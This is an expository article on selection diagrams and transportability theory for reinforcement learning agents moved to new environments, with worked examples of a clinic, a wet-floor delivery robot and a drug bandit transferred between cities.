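# Selection Diagrams, Transportability and Reinforcement Learning Agents Deployed in Changed Environments

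## Causal models, interventions and trained policies

Causal inference is the branch of statistics and computer science that studies what can be learned from data about the effects of actions. In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to act so as to collect reward. The two fields developed separately, but both bear on a practical problem. Engineers usually train an agent in one environment (a simulator, a game, the records of one hospital) and then use it in another that differs in some ways but not others. Transportability theory, which the computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim developed in the 2010s, provides graphical tests for whether a causal quantity learned in one environment can be computed for another. Its main tool is the selection diagram, a causal graph with extra nodes that mark where the two environments may differ. Every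 selection diagram is based on an ordinary causal model, which can be explained with an example of three variables.

### Mechanisms and diagrams

A mechanism is the function, together with its random inputs, that determines one variable from its direct causes. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, describe a clinic that has two treatments for a chronic disease. The variables are the patient's age $U$, rescaled so that it runs evenly from 0 to 1; the treatment $X$, which is 0 or 1; and recovery $Y$, which is 1 if the patient recovers and 0 if not. Two mechanisms generate the records:

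$$X \leftarrow 1 \text{ if } U < 0.8, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

$$Y \leftarrow 1 \text{ if } U < 0.4 - \Delta X, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

The arrow denotes assignment, so the right side determines the left but not the reverse. Under these assignments, the physicians give treatment 1 to everyone except the oldest fifth of their patients. Patients recover if they are below an age limit, which treatment 1 lowers by $\Delta$, a number between 0 and 0.4. When $\Delta = 0.1$, treatment 0 is better for every patient whose recovery depends on the choice of treatment.

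A structural causal model consists of all such mechanisms and the probability distribution of the unobserved inputs. Which inputs count as unobserved depends on the observer. For example, the patients' ages are unobserved for a program that learns from records with ages removed, even though the physicians know them.

The causal diagram of the clinic keeps only an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects, here $U \to X$, $U \to Y$ and $X \to Y$. (Many authors omit $U$ and draw a dashed double-headed arrow between $X$ and $Y$ instead.) It doesn't show the numbers or which treatment is better. A clinic in which patients recover if $U < 0.4 + \Delta X$ has the same diagram, even though treatment 1 is the better one there. Because an arrow only allows for a direct influence, the diagram's substantive assumptions are its missing arrows, each of which rules one out.

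### Observing a treatment and setting it

Suppose the program reads the clinic's records and compares recovery rates. Every patient on treatment 0 is older than 0.8, so none of them recovers. Of the patients on treatment 1, a share of $0.3/0.8 = 0.375$ recovers. Treatment 1 therefore has the higher recovery rate in the records, but it is the wrong answer.

An intervention, written $do(x)$, sets the treatment to $x$ by replacing the physicians' mechanism in the model with the constant $x$ and leaving everything else unchanged. If everyone receives treatment 0, all patients younger than 0.4 recover; if everyone receives treatment 1, only those younger than 0.3 do.

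| | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery among patients seen to receive it, $P(Y=1 \mid X=x)$ | 0 | 0.375 |
| Recovery if everyone receives it, $P(Y=1 \mid do(x))$ | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Age is an unobserved confounder here, an unmeasured common cause of treatment and recovery. A pair of formulas that da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, give for rewards locates the trouble exactly. In the clinic's notation, and with age cut into brackets so that a sum will do, they read:

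$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_u P(y \mid x, u)\, P(u \mid x)$$

$$P(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_u P(y \mid x, u)\, P(u)$$

Both lines average the same recovery rates over age, but the first weights them by the ages of the patients who received treatment $x$ and the second by the ages of all patients. The weights differ when physicians' choice of treatment depends on age. In that case, collecting more records makes the first average more precise but doesn't remove its bias.

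### Chains, forks and colliders

Researchers use d-separation to work out from a diagram which variables are independent of each other, and under what conditions. They trace every path between two variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows, and check whether it is open, meaning that it can carry an association, or blocked. Hartwig, Feeney and Davies (2025), in *D-separation for applied researchers*, use an example about height to explain all three basic path shapes.

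Good nutrition makes people taller, and tall people are more likely to play basketball, which gives the chain nutrition → height → basketball. In this diagram, nutrition affects basketball only through height, so conditioning on height, the middle variable, blocks the path. Nutrition and basketball are therefore associated in the population as a whole but not among people of the same height.

If height also affects shoe size, the graph contains the fork basketball ← height → shoe size. Basketball players wear larger shoes, although neither playing basketball nor shoe size causes the other. Conditioning on height again blocks the path. The clinic has a similar fork, treatment ← age → recovery. The program cannot condition on age because it never observes it, but $do(x)$ removes the path by cutting the arrow from age to treatment.

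A collider, by contrast, blocks a path until we condition on it. Sex and nutrition both affect height (sex → height ← nutrition), and they may well be independent of each other. But among tall people, learning that someone is female makes it likelier that she was well nourished, because an undernourished woman is seldom tall. Conditioning on a common effect creates dependence between its causes because, once the effect is known, evidence against one cause is evidence for the other. If we toss two fair coins and keep only the rounds with exactly one head, the first coin determines the second. Conditioning on a consequence of the collider does the same thing more weakly, so a study that recruits only basketball players will also find sex and nutrition associated.

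Given a set of conditioned variables, a path is open if none of its non-colliders is in the set and every collider on it either is in the set or has a descendant there. If no path between two variables is open, the set d-separates them, and they are independent given that set in every distribution that fits the diagram. An open path guarantees dependence in at least one such distribution, but not in all of them. Hartwig and colleagues stress that d-separation only gives the implications of the diagram somebody drew, and that whether the diagram is right is nearly always open to debate.

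### The reinforcement learning loop as a diagram

A reinforcement learning agent interacts with its environment in steps. At step $t$, the environment is in state $Z_t$. The agent receives an observation $O_t$, which may reveal the state fully or only in part, and chooses an action $A_t$. The environment then returns a reward $R_t$ and moves to state $Z_{t+1}$. In Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the agent aims to find a policy that maximizes the expected sum of rewards, usually without knowing the probabilities that govern the environment's responses.

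Over two steps, the loop is this causal diagram:

```
Step 1:            Z_1 → O_1 → A_1        Z_1 → R_1 ← A_1

From 1 to 2:       Z_1 → Z_2 ← A_1

Step 2:            Z_2 → O_2 → A_2        Z_2 → R_2 ← A_2

With a memory:     O_1 → A_2 ← A_1
```

If the observation always reveals the state, the system is a Markov decision process. The present state and action then d-separate everything earlier from everything later, so the agent can ignore the past. Otherwise, the system is partially observable. The path $O_1 \leftarrow Z_1 \to Z_2 \to R_2$ does not run through the current observation, $O_2$, so conditioning on $O_2$ leaves the path open, and $O_1$ still carries information about the coming reward. Agents with a partial view may therefore need a memory or some running estimate of the state, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes.

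### A policy is a soft intervention

A decision rule maps what the agent observes at one step to an action, or to probabilities over actions. A policy is a set of these rules, one for each step. In causal terms, the policy is the mechanism of the action nodes, and *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda* (2018) described switching policies as an intervention that replaces that mechanism.

Replacing the action's mechanism with a policy is a soft intervention, because the action still responds to what the agent observes, whereas $do(x)$ makes the action a constant and removes all its causes. On the diagram, this means erasing every arrow into the action node, then drawing new arrows into it from the decision rule's inputs. All other mechanisms stay the same. Soft interventions can also be partial. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) treats following an expert most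 of the time and acting at random with probability $\sigma$ as a soft intervention. The larger $\sigma$ is, the less the expert's hidden intentions influence the action.

Write $h_t$ for the observations and earlier actions that the agent has available at step $t$. If there are no unobserved confounders, the probability of a whole run of $T$ steps under the policy $\pi$ factorizes:

$$P_\pi = P(z_1) \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(o_t \mid z_t)\; \pi_t(a_t \mid h_t)\; P(r_t \mid z_t, a_t)\; P(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t)$$

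Only the factors $\pi_t$ belong to the agent. Each training update changes these factors and is a soft intervention in a fixed environment. Moving the agent to a new environment leaves $\pi_t$ unchanged and changes one or more of the other factors. But because the factors are multiplied together, a new policy also changes how often each state occurs, and therefore what data the agent learns from next.

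When an agent acts for itself, its choices depend only on inputs it has recorded and its own random noise, so no hidden variable can influence both the choice and the result. Bareinboim and colleagues prove this for policies in general. An agent that learns from somebody else's records lacks this protection, as their inventory example shows. A manager decides each day whether to order stock, and an unrecorded factor affects both the order and the day's profit. In the records, the average profit is 0.1 for every combination of stock level and order (each coded 0 or 1), so the order seems not to matter. Yet an agent that places the orders itself, and always sets the order equal to the stock level, earns an average of 0.82 a day. The records and the agent's own experience both have the form of a valid Markov decision process, so someone who does not know how the data arose cannot tell which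 kind they have or find the best policy from them, however many samples there are.

### Identification, estimation and optimization

That last claim is about identification. A quantity is identifiable if the assumptions, together with unlimited data of the available kind, leave only one possible value for it. A quantity is not identifiable if two models satisfy the assumptions and generate identical data of that kind but give the quantity different values.

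The clinic makes this easy. Keep the physicians' rule and consider three biologies. In the original one, patients recover below age 0.4 on treatment 0 and below 0.3 on treatment 1. In another, they recover below 0.3 whatever they take. In the last, they recover below 0.3 on treatment 1 and never on treatment 0. The records come out the same in all three clinics: patients under 0.3 receive treatment 1 and recover, those between 0.3 and 0.8 receive treatment 1 and do not, and the rest receive treatment 0 and do not. But treatment 0 is better in the first clinic, neither is better in the second, and treatment 1 is better in the third. (The formal definition compares only models in which every combination of values has some chance of occurring. Reversing the outcome of one random patient in a hundred, in all three clinics, satisfies it and leaves the point standing.)

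Estimation concerns how closely a finite sample approximates an identifiable quantity. Suppose the program randomly assigns the two treatments to equal halves of $N$ patients. The effect is now identifiable, and a bound that Bareinboim and colleagues use puts the probability that the worse treatment appears better at no more than $e^{-N\Delta^2/8}$. With $\Delta = 0.1$, the bound is 29 percent for 1,000 patients and 0.2 percent for 5,000, though the true probabilities are much lower. Increasing $N$ reduces this error but not the error from the physicians' records.

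Optimization is the search for the policy with the highest expected reward:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t R_t\Big]$$

In the clinic the search is trivial. A rule that gives treatment 1 with probability $p$ achieves a recovery rate of $0.4 - 0.1p$, so the best choice is $p = 0$. For a neural network that plays a video game, the formula defines a target, but the engineers get whatever policy the search had reached when they stopped it. An identification result concerns a quantity specified in advance, such as the expected reward of a given policy, but the policy that training returns is not known until training ends, and it is selected because it scored well in one particular environment.

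Suppose the program has learned from its own trials to give treatment 0, and the clinic's owners then install it in a second clinic. If the patients there are older, with ages spread evenly from 0.2 to 1, the recovery rate drops from 0.4 to 0.25, but treatment 0 is still the better choice (treatment 1 would give 0.125). If instead the disease responds differently, so that patients recover when $U < 0.4 + \Delta X$, the recovery rate stays at 0.4, but the program is now giving everyone the worse treatment. Good results in the first clinic are compatible with either outcome. Trained networks add a further uncertainty, because two networks with the same training score may follow different rules and behave differently only in the new environment. If an agent did well in training and its new environment differs in some way, what can we conclude about the reward it will earn, whether its policy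 is still the best one, and what it will do?

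## How a selection diagram marks what changes and what then carries over

What carries over from one environment to another depends on which mechanisms differ between them, so those differences must be written down first. Pearl and Bareinboim (2011) introduced the selection diagram for this purpose in *Transportability of Causal and Statistical Relations*. Their examples come from clinical trials, but they remark that the same problem arises when a robot trained in a simulator moves to a place where experiments are costly or impossible.

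In the first example, researchers run a randomized trial in Los Angeles and estimate the effect of a treatment $X$ on an outcome $Y$ in every age group $Z$. They want to know the effect in New York City, where people are older on average and nobody has run a trial.

### Marking what may differ

To build a selection diagram, start from the causal diagram that the two environments share. For every variable whose mechanism might differ, add a selection node $S$ with an arrow into that variable. A mechanism differs if its function does, or if the distribution of its unobserved inputs does. For the two cities, the only selection node points at age:

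```
S → Z        Z → X → Y        Z → Y
```

(The arrow from age to treatment is there because older people seek treatment more often.) The selection node works as a switch. One of its values gives age the Los Angeles distribution, and the other, $s^*$, gives it the New York distribution. A star marks quantities in the new environment, so $P^*(y \mid do(x))$ equals $P(y \mid do(x), s^*)$. This turns a question about two environments into a question about one model with an extra variable, and d-separation applies to that model as usual. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) extends this approach to several environments by giving the selection node more values.

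The environments may even differ in which variables affect which. If $X$ affects $Y$ in only one of them, the diagram keeps the arrow from $X$ to $Y$, and a selection node on $Y$ disables that arrow in the other.

*Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) notes that a selection node marks only a possible difference between environments. An unnecessary node therefore can't make a conclusion wrong; at worst, it blocks a valid transfer. Leaving a node out is riskier, because that means assuming the mechanism is the same in both environments. In the two-city diagram, $Y$ has no selection node, which amounts to assuming that New Yorkers of a given age respond to the treatment exactly as Angelenos of that age do, and that any unmeasured influences on their response are equally common in both cities.

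Bareinboim and Pearl (2013), in *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results*, compare missing selection nodes to the missing arrows in an ordinary causal diagram, because both are assumptions needed to draw any conclusion. If every variable has a selection node, nothing learned in one environment carries over to the other. A missing node is a stronger claim when there are several training environments, because it then means that the mechanism is identical in all of them (*On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits*, 2025).

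Data alone can't show where the selection nodes belong. Suppose the trial in Los Angeles recorded language skill instead of age. Skill grows with age but doesn't itself affect the outcome, and New Yorkers turn out to be more skilled. They may be older than Angelenos, or they may be the same age and have learned earlier. The treatment could work differently in New York if they are older, but its effect is the same as in Los Angeles if they only learned earlier. Records that omit age are consistent with both explanations. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, concede that placing the nodes takes more background knowledge than drawing a single causal diagram, but argue that nobody can justify transferring a result without that knowledge.

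### Selection nodes in the reinforcement learning loop

Four mechanisms in the reinforcement learning loop belong to the environment, and each can have its own selection node:

```
Initial state:    S_init → Z_1
Transition:       Z_t → Z_t+1 ← A_t        S_trans → Z_t+1
Sensor:           Z_t → O_t                S_sens → O_t
Reward:           Z_t → R_t ← A_t          S_rew → R_t
Policy:           O_t → A_t                (no selection node)
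```

Each selection node allows one factor in the probability of a run to change: $P(z_1)$, $P(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t)$, $P(o_t \mid z_t)$ or $P(r_t \mid z_t, a_t)$. The last three factors recur at every step, so their selection nodes point at every copy of the variable. The action has no selection node because the engineers deploy the policy unchanged.

A delivery robot learns to carry parcels in one warehouse and then works in another, where rain blows in through the loading doors. More of its trips start on a wet floor, but a wet floor is no more slippery than in the first warehouse. A selection node pointing to the initial state represents this difference.

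A node on the transition marks a change such as a smoother warehouse floor, on which the robot takes longer to stop from the same speed. Software agents can face the same kind of change. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes language-model agents that train with tools that always respond, then have to work with tools that time out or return incomplete answers.

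If the second warehouse has dimmer lights, the node belongs on the sensor, because the floor and the parcels are the same but the camera images are not. Da Costa Cunha and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, where steering may move a car the same way in the simulator and on the road, but the rendered images differ a lot from real ones. A change in the user's language can have this effect on language-model agents, because the request is the same but the text the agent receives is different. Liu and colleagues cite tests in which a switch from English to Chinese raised the error rate from 13.5 to 28.5 percent for GPT-5, a 2025 model from OpenAI, and from 5.5 to 46.5 percent for Qwen3-Next-80B. The models often chose the right tool but filled in a value in Chinese where the tool required English.

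A selection node on the reward marks a change in how the reward is calculated, as when a warehouse owner starts to penalize late parcels. The same node applies when an agent learns to pick tools for accuracy alone and is then deployed where each call and each second of delay also lowers the reward.

Liu and colleagues also list gaps in the action, such as motors that carry out a command late or with the wrong force. These need no separate node because the agent issues the same command and only the transition differs. New tools available to the agent are harder to represent, since the two models behind a selection diagram normally have the same variables with the same possible values. A fall in reward does not always require a node on the reward. For example, a robot that skids and drops its parcels earns less under the same rule for scoring deliveries.

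Huang, Feng and colleagues (2021) built AdaRL, a learning method, on nearly the same graph. They attach "change factors" to the transition, the sensor and the reward, and split the state into components so that a factor can point at only some of them. In one example, the screen of the video game Pong is rotated by different angles and covered in different amounts of random noise. The policy takes the rotation as an input and ignores the amount of noise, which doesn't affect the best move. In a new environment, the agent estimates the rotation from a few samples and can then play without further training. Unlike Pearl and Bareinboim, who take the selection nodes from background knowledge, Huang and colleagues estimate the changes from data from several training environments. This requires further assumptions, including that every independence in the data reflects the structure of the graph.

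### The transport formula

Whether an effect carries over depends on whether the selection nodes can still influence the outcome once we condition on the right variables. To check this, first erase all arrows into $X$, as for any intervention $do(x)$. A set of variables $Z$ is S-admissible if $Z$ and $X$ together d-separate the selection nodes from $Y$ in the diagram that remains. (Without a time index, $Z$ stands for any such set. In the reinforcement learning loop, it could be the initial state $Z_1$.)

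In the two-city diagram, age ($Z$) is S-admissible. Erasing its arrow into the treatment leaves $S \to Z \to Y \leftarrow X$, and conditioning on age blocks the only path from $S$ to $Y$. If New Yorkers instead differ only in learning the language earlier, the diagram contains the path $S \to \text{skill} \leftarrow \text{age} \to Y$. Skill is a collider on this path, so conditioning on it opens the path. The empty set is therefore S-admissible but skill is not, and a researcher who adjusts for skill introduces an error. A selection node pointing into $X$ never matters, because intervening on $X$ erases the node's arrow.

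If $Z$ is S-admissible and the action cannot affect it, the transport formula follows in a few steps:

$$
\begin{aligned}
P^*(y \mid do(x)) &= P(y \mid do(x), s^*) \\
&= \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z, s^*)\, P(z \mid do(x), s^*) \\
&= \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\, P(z \mid do(x), s^*) \\
&= \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\, P^*(z)
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line sets the switch to the new environment, and the second splits the population by the value of $Z$. We can then drop $s^*$ from the outcome's probability because $Z$ is S-admissible. In the last line, $do(x)$ disappears from the weights because the action comes too late to change $Z$, and $P(z \mid s^*)$ is $P^*(z)$ by definition.

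The effects $P(y \mid do(x), z)$ come from experiments in the training environment, while the weights $P^*(z)$ require only passive observation in the new one. To predict the effect in New York, the researchers need the city's age distribution but not a second trial.

When the action affects $Z$, the last step fails. Pearl and Bareinboim discuss a treatment that acts partly through a biological marker, which responds differently in the new population. The weights must then be $P^*(z \mid do(x))$, the distribution of marker levels under the treatment in that population. This matters for agents because their actions influence every state after the first. The simple formula handles different starting conditions, but a changed transition requires data on how states follow actions in the new environment.

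The formula also has a coverage requirement: every value of $Z$ that occurs in the new environment must occur in the training data too, together with each action of interest. *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (2023) states the part about $Z$ as an inclusion of one population's range of values in the other's, which in the present notation is

$$P^*(z) > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; P(z) > 0$$

A check for d-separation doesn't test whether anyone has measured the quantity that is supposed to carry over. Suppose a robot has never driven on a wet floor. The diagram may correctly imply that its success rate on wet floors would be the same in the training warehouse and the new one, but nobody has measured that rate.

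*Transportability without positivity* (2023) reviews two common remedies for poor coverage. Researchers can restrict their conclusions to the part of the new population that the training data cover, but this no longer answers the original question. Or they can drop the variables that lack coverage from $Z$, which is safe only if leaving them out causes little or no bias. *Transportable inference using target population summary statistics under covariate shift* (2026) also lists poor coverage among the reasons its estimation method may not converge. Reinforcement learning makes coverage harder to achieve because the agent collects its own data. Once it favours one action in some state, it rarely tries the others there, so it gathers little evidence about them.

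### A diagram in which transport fails

Transport can fail even with full coverage and unlimited data. In the smallest diagram where this happens, the selection node points at the outcome, and the action and the outcome share an unobserved confounder $U$:

```
X → Y ← S        X ← U → Y
```

Bareinboim and Pearl prove the failure with two abstract models, restated here as a medical example. Half of all patients carry a certain gene. The physicians know who carries it but don't record it, and they give treatment 1 to carriers and treatment 0 to everyone else. In the first city, patients stay ill exactly when the treatment doesn't match the gene, so all the physicians' patients recover, but half of the patients in a randomized trial stay ill. The only data from the second city are its physicians' records, which show that every patient stays ill.

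Two explanations fit. Perhaps the disease in the second city responds the other way round, so that patients stay ill exactly when the treatment does match the gene. Or perhaps neither treatment works there at all. If everyone in the second city received treatment 1, half of them would stay ill under the first explanation and all of them under the second. Both explanations agree with the trial and with both cities' records, so no formula can compute the effect from these data, although data of this kind may still confine an effect to a range. (The formal definition requires the same small change as in the three clinics earlier, a few randomly reversed outcomes.)

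Without the confounder, the same selection node doesn't prevent us from finding the effect. In $X \to Y \leftarrow S$, we can compute the effect from the second city's records alone, because $P^*(y \mid do(x)) = P^*(y \mid x)$. Whether an effect is transportable thus depends on the available data as well as the diagram. An agent that goes straight from a simulator to a place where nobody has collected data has no such records, so a selection node on the transition or the reward will usually leave the value of its policy undetermined, even without confounding.

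### From fixed actions to policies

The transport formula covers fixed actions, but a policy is a soft intervention. Correa and Bareinboim (2020), in *General Transportability of Soft Interventions*, extended the theory to policies. They use the example of a rover that trains for months in the California desert and then has to dig on Mars with as little trial and error as possible. Their main theorem reduces the effect of a policy to the effects of fixed actions, weighted by how often the policy chooses each one. For a single decision with a rule $\pi(x \mid z)$ that reads an S-admissible $Z$, this gives

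$$P^*_\pi(y) = \sum_{z,\,x} P(y \mid do(x), z)\; \pi(x \mid z)\; P^*(z)$$

The engineers supply $\pi$, so the causal theory only has to account for the other two factors.

Transporting the effect of a policy can still require more than transporting the effect of a fixed action. The policy's inputs become causes of the action, and through it of the outcome, so the theorem requires the joint distribution of the outcome and those inputs under each fixed action. Suppose again that New Yorkers learn languages earlier and that nobody measured age. The effect of treating everyone carries over directly from Los Angeles, but the effect of treating only people with high language skill does not, because the same skill level goes with a different mix of ages in New York. Correa and Bareinboim give a larger diagram in which the effect of a fixed action is also transportable but the effect of a policy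 is not.

Combining data from several places can sometimes answer a question that no single source can. In another of their examples, a hospital plans a new protocol with two treatments in sequence, and doctors check for a secondary condition in between. Two other hospitals have run controlled studies. Hospital A may differ from the planning hospital in how survival depends on treatment, and hospital B in how the secondary condition arises. The planners can use A's data to learn how the first treatment affects the secondary condition, and B's data to learn how both treatments affect survival. They can then combine these results with the new protocol's rules for who gets which treatment to calculate the survival rate under that protocol.

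Correa and Bareinboim provide an algorithm called σ-TR to decide such cases in general. It takes the selection diagrams, a list of the available data and a policy, and returns either a formula for the policy's effect or a report of failure. The algorithm is complete, meaning it finds a formula whenever one exists. When it fails, two models fit the diagrams and all the data but give different values for the effect, like the two explanations of the second city's records. Pearl and Bareinboim's original step-by-step test could miss transportable effects, but the 2013 algorithm is complete for fixed actions.

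Completeness is relative to the inputs, so an algorithm that fails may still return a formula if given more data or stronger assumptions. The theory allows every variable to alter the effect of every other, and Pearl and Bareinboim point out that more effects become transportable if researchers can rule out some of these interactions. Completeness does not prevent errors from a wrong diagram or a small sample. σ-TR also evaluates only the policy it is given and does not search for the best one.

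### The robot on the wet floor

An invented example shows what the formula can tell an engineer. The delivery robot chooses one speed for each trip, fast or slow, and the floor is either dry or wet. During training, the engineers measured how often trips succeed:

| | Dry floor | Wet floor |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Slow | 0.80 | 0.75 |

The floor is wet on 10 percent of trips in training and on 60 percent at deployment. The only selection node points at the floor, so the floor is S-admissible. The robot has tried both speeds on both kinds of floor, so the coverage requirement holds as well. If the robot always drives fast, its success rate is

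$$\text{training: } 0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.40 = 0.895$$

$$\text{deployment: } 0.4 \times 0.95 + 0.6 \times 0.40 = 0.62$$

The same calculation for two other policies completes the comparison:

| Policy | Training | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 0.895 | 0.62 |
| Always slow | 0.795 | 0.77 |
| Fast on dry floor, slow on wet | 0.93 | 0.83 |

To calculate the deployment figures, the engineers need to measure only the share of trips on a wet floor in the new warehouse. But the training trips on wet floors now count six times as much as before. If the robot made 1,000 training trips at random speeds, only about 50 were fast trips on a wet floor, so the measured rate of 0.40 has a standard error of about 0.07. An error of that size shifts the training value of "always fast" by 0.007 and its deployment value by 0.04.

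Suppose the robot can't see whether the floor is wet, so it has to use one speed for all trips. (Robots often lack such information. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of one that sees an object without knowing its mass or friction.) Driving fast is better by 0.10 in training, but driving slowly is better by 0.15 at deployment. The two speeds do equally well when 30 percent of trips are on a wet floor. Above that percentage, driving slowly is better, even though none of the four success rates has changed.

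A robot that sees the floor should drive fast on a dry floor and slowly on a wet one. This rule is best in both warehouses because the better speed on a given floor doesn't depend on how common that floor is. The robot's success rate still falls from 0.93 to 0.83 because even the better speed succeeds less often on a wet floor.

### Value, best policy and behaviour

Asking whether a policy "transfers" can mean any of three things. One is how much reward the policy will earn in the new environment, which is its value there. The transport formula and its extension to policies give this value when it can be determined.

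Another is which policy is best. Value and best policy can change independently. The robot that sees the floor loses 0.10 in value but has no regret, because no other policy would do better. The robot that can't see it, and goes on driving fast, has a regret of 0.15. In the clinic with the reversed disease, it was the best treatment that changed and not the recovery rate. The best policy is sometimes the easier question, too. For the robot that sees the floor, the engineers can tell which rule is best without knowing how often the new floor is wet, as long as the four success rates stay the same. (The Sokoban case below gives a general criterion for decision rules.)

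The formula takes the policy $\pi$ as given, so it does not determine what a trained agent will do. Suppose the robot has a camera that shows whether the floor is wet, but every floor in training was dry. A network that has learned to drive fast on dry floors and slowly on wet ones succeeds on 95 percent of its training trips, and so does a network that has learned to drive fast everywhere. In the new warehouse, the first will succeed on 83 percent of trips and the second on 62 percent. Because the selection diagram and the training scores are the same for both, the engineers must examine the network itself to find out which one they have, for instance by showing it pictures of a wet floor before it makes any deliveries.

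## Choosing a treatment in Boston from data gathered in Houston

A bandit is the simplest kind of reinforcement learning problem. The learner picks one action from a fixed list, sees its reward, and picks again. Its choices do not affect the situation it faces next, so each action is an intervention much like a treatment in the clinical trials Pearl and Bareinboim had in mind. Min Woo Park and Sanghack Lee, of Seoul National University, worked out how a bandit learner in one place can use data from another. *On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits*, published in November 2025, presents the method, and *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, published in November 2026, gives a longer and partly corrected account.

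### The drug example

Physicians in Boston want to know which drugs to give patients with cardiovascular disease, and they have data from Houston. They can prescribe an antihypertensive drug $X_1$ and an anti-diabetic drug $X_2$. Blood pressure $W$ affects the outcome $Y$, but physicians cannot set it directly. An unrecorded trait $U$, such as diet or exercise, influences both blood pressure and whether a patient receives the anti-diabetic drug.

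```
X1 → W → Y ← X2        W ← U → X2
S_W → W                S_X2 → X2
```

The two cities differ only in how common the trait is. Because $U$ is an unobserved input of two mechanisms, the diagram needs a selection node on each. The outcome needs no selection node because its mechanism is the same in both cities.

All variables are 0 or 1. $W=1$ means healthy blood pressure, and $Y=1$ means a good outcome. Blood pressure is healthy if exactly one of $X_1$ and $U$ is 1, so the antihypertensive drug helps patients without the trait and harms patients with it. Physicians normally give the anti-diabetic drug to exactly the patients with the trait. The trait occurs in 40 percent of patients in Houston and 70 percent in Boston.

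The numbers in the 2025 paper don't fit its rule for the outcome, which sets $Y=1$ only when $W$ (healthy blood pressure) and $X_2$ (the anti-diabetic drug) are both 1. Patients on the antihypertensive drug have healthy blood pressure only if they lack the trait, but they receive the anti-diabetic drug only if they have it, so under this rule the antihypertensive drug would never produce a good outcome in either city. The printed success rates (0.6 with the antihypertensive drug and 0.4 without it in Houston, 0.3 with it in Boston) follow from the simpler rule $Y=W$. The 2026 version keeps the diagram but drops the numbers.

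Under $Y=W$, however, the anti-diabetic drug has no effect. We can fix the example by letting the outcome equal $W$ in a random 80 percent of patients and $X_2$ in the rest. The antihypertensive drug then raises the success rate from 0.40 to 0.56 in Houston but lowers it from 0.70 to 0.38 in Boston. Patients with the same trait respond identically in both cities, but the drug helps a majority of patients in Houston and a minority in Boston. If somebody had recorded the trait, the transport formula would correct for this difference, as it did for age in Los Angeles and New York.

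### Which actions are worth trying

In a structural causal bandit, an action specifies which variables to set and what values to give them. The learner in Boston can give each of the two drugs to everyone, give it to no one, or leave the choice to the physicians, so it has nine actions.

The diagram rules out three of them before any data arrive. The antihypertensive drug shares no hidden cause with the other variables, so leaving it to the physicians only averages over giving it and withholding it, and the better of those two is at least as good as the average. The anti-diabetic drug is different. Physicians' prescriptions depend on the trait, which the learner can't see, so their choices might beat any fixed rule. Six actions remain:

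| Antihypertensive drug | Anti-diabetic drug | Success in Houston | Success in Boston |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Physicians choose | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| No one | Physicians choose | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Everyone | Everyone | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| No one | Everyone | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Everyone | No one | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| No one | No one | 0.32 | 0.56 |

Park and Lee call the corresponding sets of variables possibly optimal because for each set there is a model consistent with the diagram in which setting those variables is strictly best. In Houston, the best action is to give everyone both drugs. A learner that copied this choice in Boston would have a regret of 0.32 per patient.

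### Taking each factor from a suitable source

To find out what carries over, Park and Lee split the expected reward of an action into factors. Variables linked by unobserved confounders stay together in one factor, and each factor describes how its variables behave when all other recorded variables are set from outside. For the antihypertensive drug, the split is

$$P^*(y \mid do(x_1)) = \sum_{w,\,x_2} P^*(w, x_2 \mid do(x_1))\; P^*(y \mid do(w, x_2))$$

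A source can supply a factor if none of its selection nodes points to a variable in that factor and its data determine the factor's value. Houston can supply the last factor but not the one for $W$ and $X_2$, since both variables have selection nodes.

The success rates for patients with and without healthy blood pressure carry over from Houston, but they are of limited use here. With the anti-diabetic drug, treatment succeeds for 100 percent of patients with healthy blood pressure and 20 percent of the others. Without it, the rates are 80 and 0 percent. The success rate in Boston must therefore be between 20 and 100 percent if everyone gets the anti-diabetic drug, and between 0 and 80 percent if no one does. Both ranges hold with or without the antihypertensive drug, so deciding whether to give that drug requires trials in Boston.

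Several sources together can do better, as in the earlier example of the two hospitals. In one of Park and Lee's abstract cases, the action sets a variable $A$, and the reward $Y$ depends on what then happens to $B$ and $C$. A hidden cause links $B$ and $Y$, so they form one factor and $C$ forms another. Source 1 has a selection node on $A$ and offers only passive records. Source 2 has a selection node on $C$ and offers experiments that set both $A$ and $C$. The two combine into

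$$P^*(y \mid do(a)) = \sum_{b,\,c} P^{1}(c \mid a, b)\; P^{2}(b, y \mid do(a, c))$$

Source 1's records show how $C$ responds to $A$ and $B$, and that mechanism is the same in the new environment. Source 2 has a different mechanism for $C$, but the experimenters there override it by setting $C$ themselves. Their results are useful even if nobody in the new environment can set $C$.

### Bounding what cannot be transported

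Sometimes a factor has no selection node in it, but hidden confounding prevents anyone from computing it from the available data. Its value may still lie within a known range. The economist Charles Manski and the epidemiologist James Robins derived such limits around 1990:

$$P(x, y) \;\le\; P(y \mid do(x)) \;\le\; P(x, y) + 1 - P(x)$$

Patients who would have received treatment $x$ anyway have the same outcome when somebody assigns it to them, so the records settle their share. The outcomes of all other patients under $x$ are unknown. In the clinic at the start, 80 percent of patients received treatment 1, and 30 percent of all patients received it and recovered. Giving it to everyone must therefore cure between 30 and 50 percent. For treatment 0, the same reasoning gives 0 to 80 percent. (The true rates were 30 and 40 percent.)

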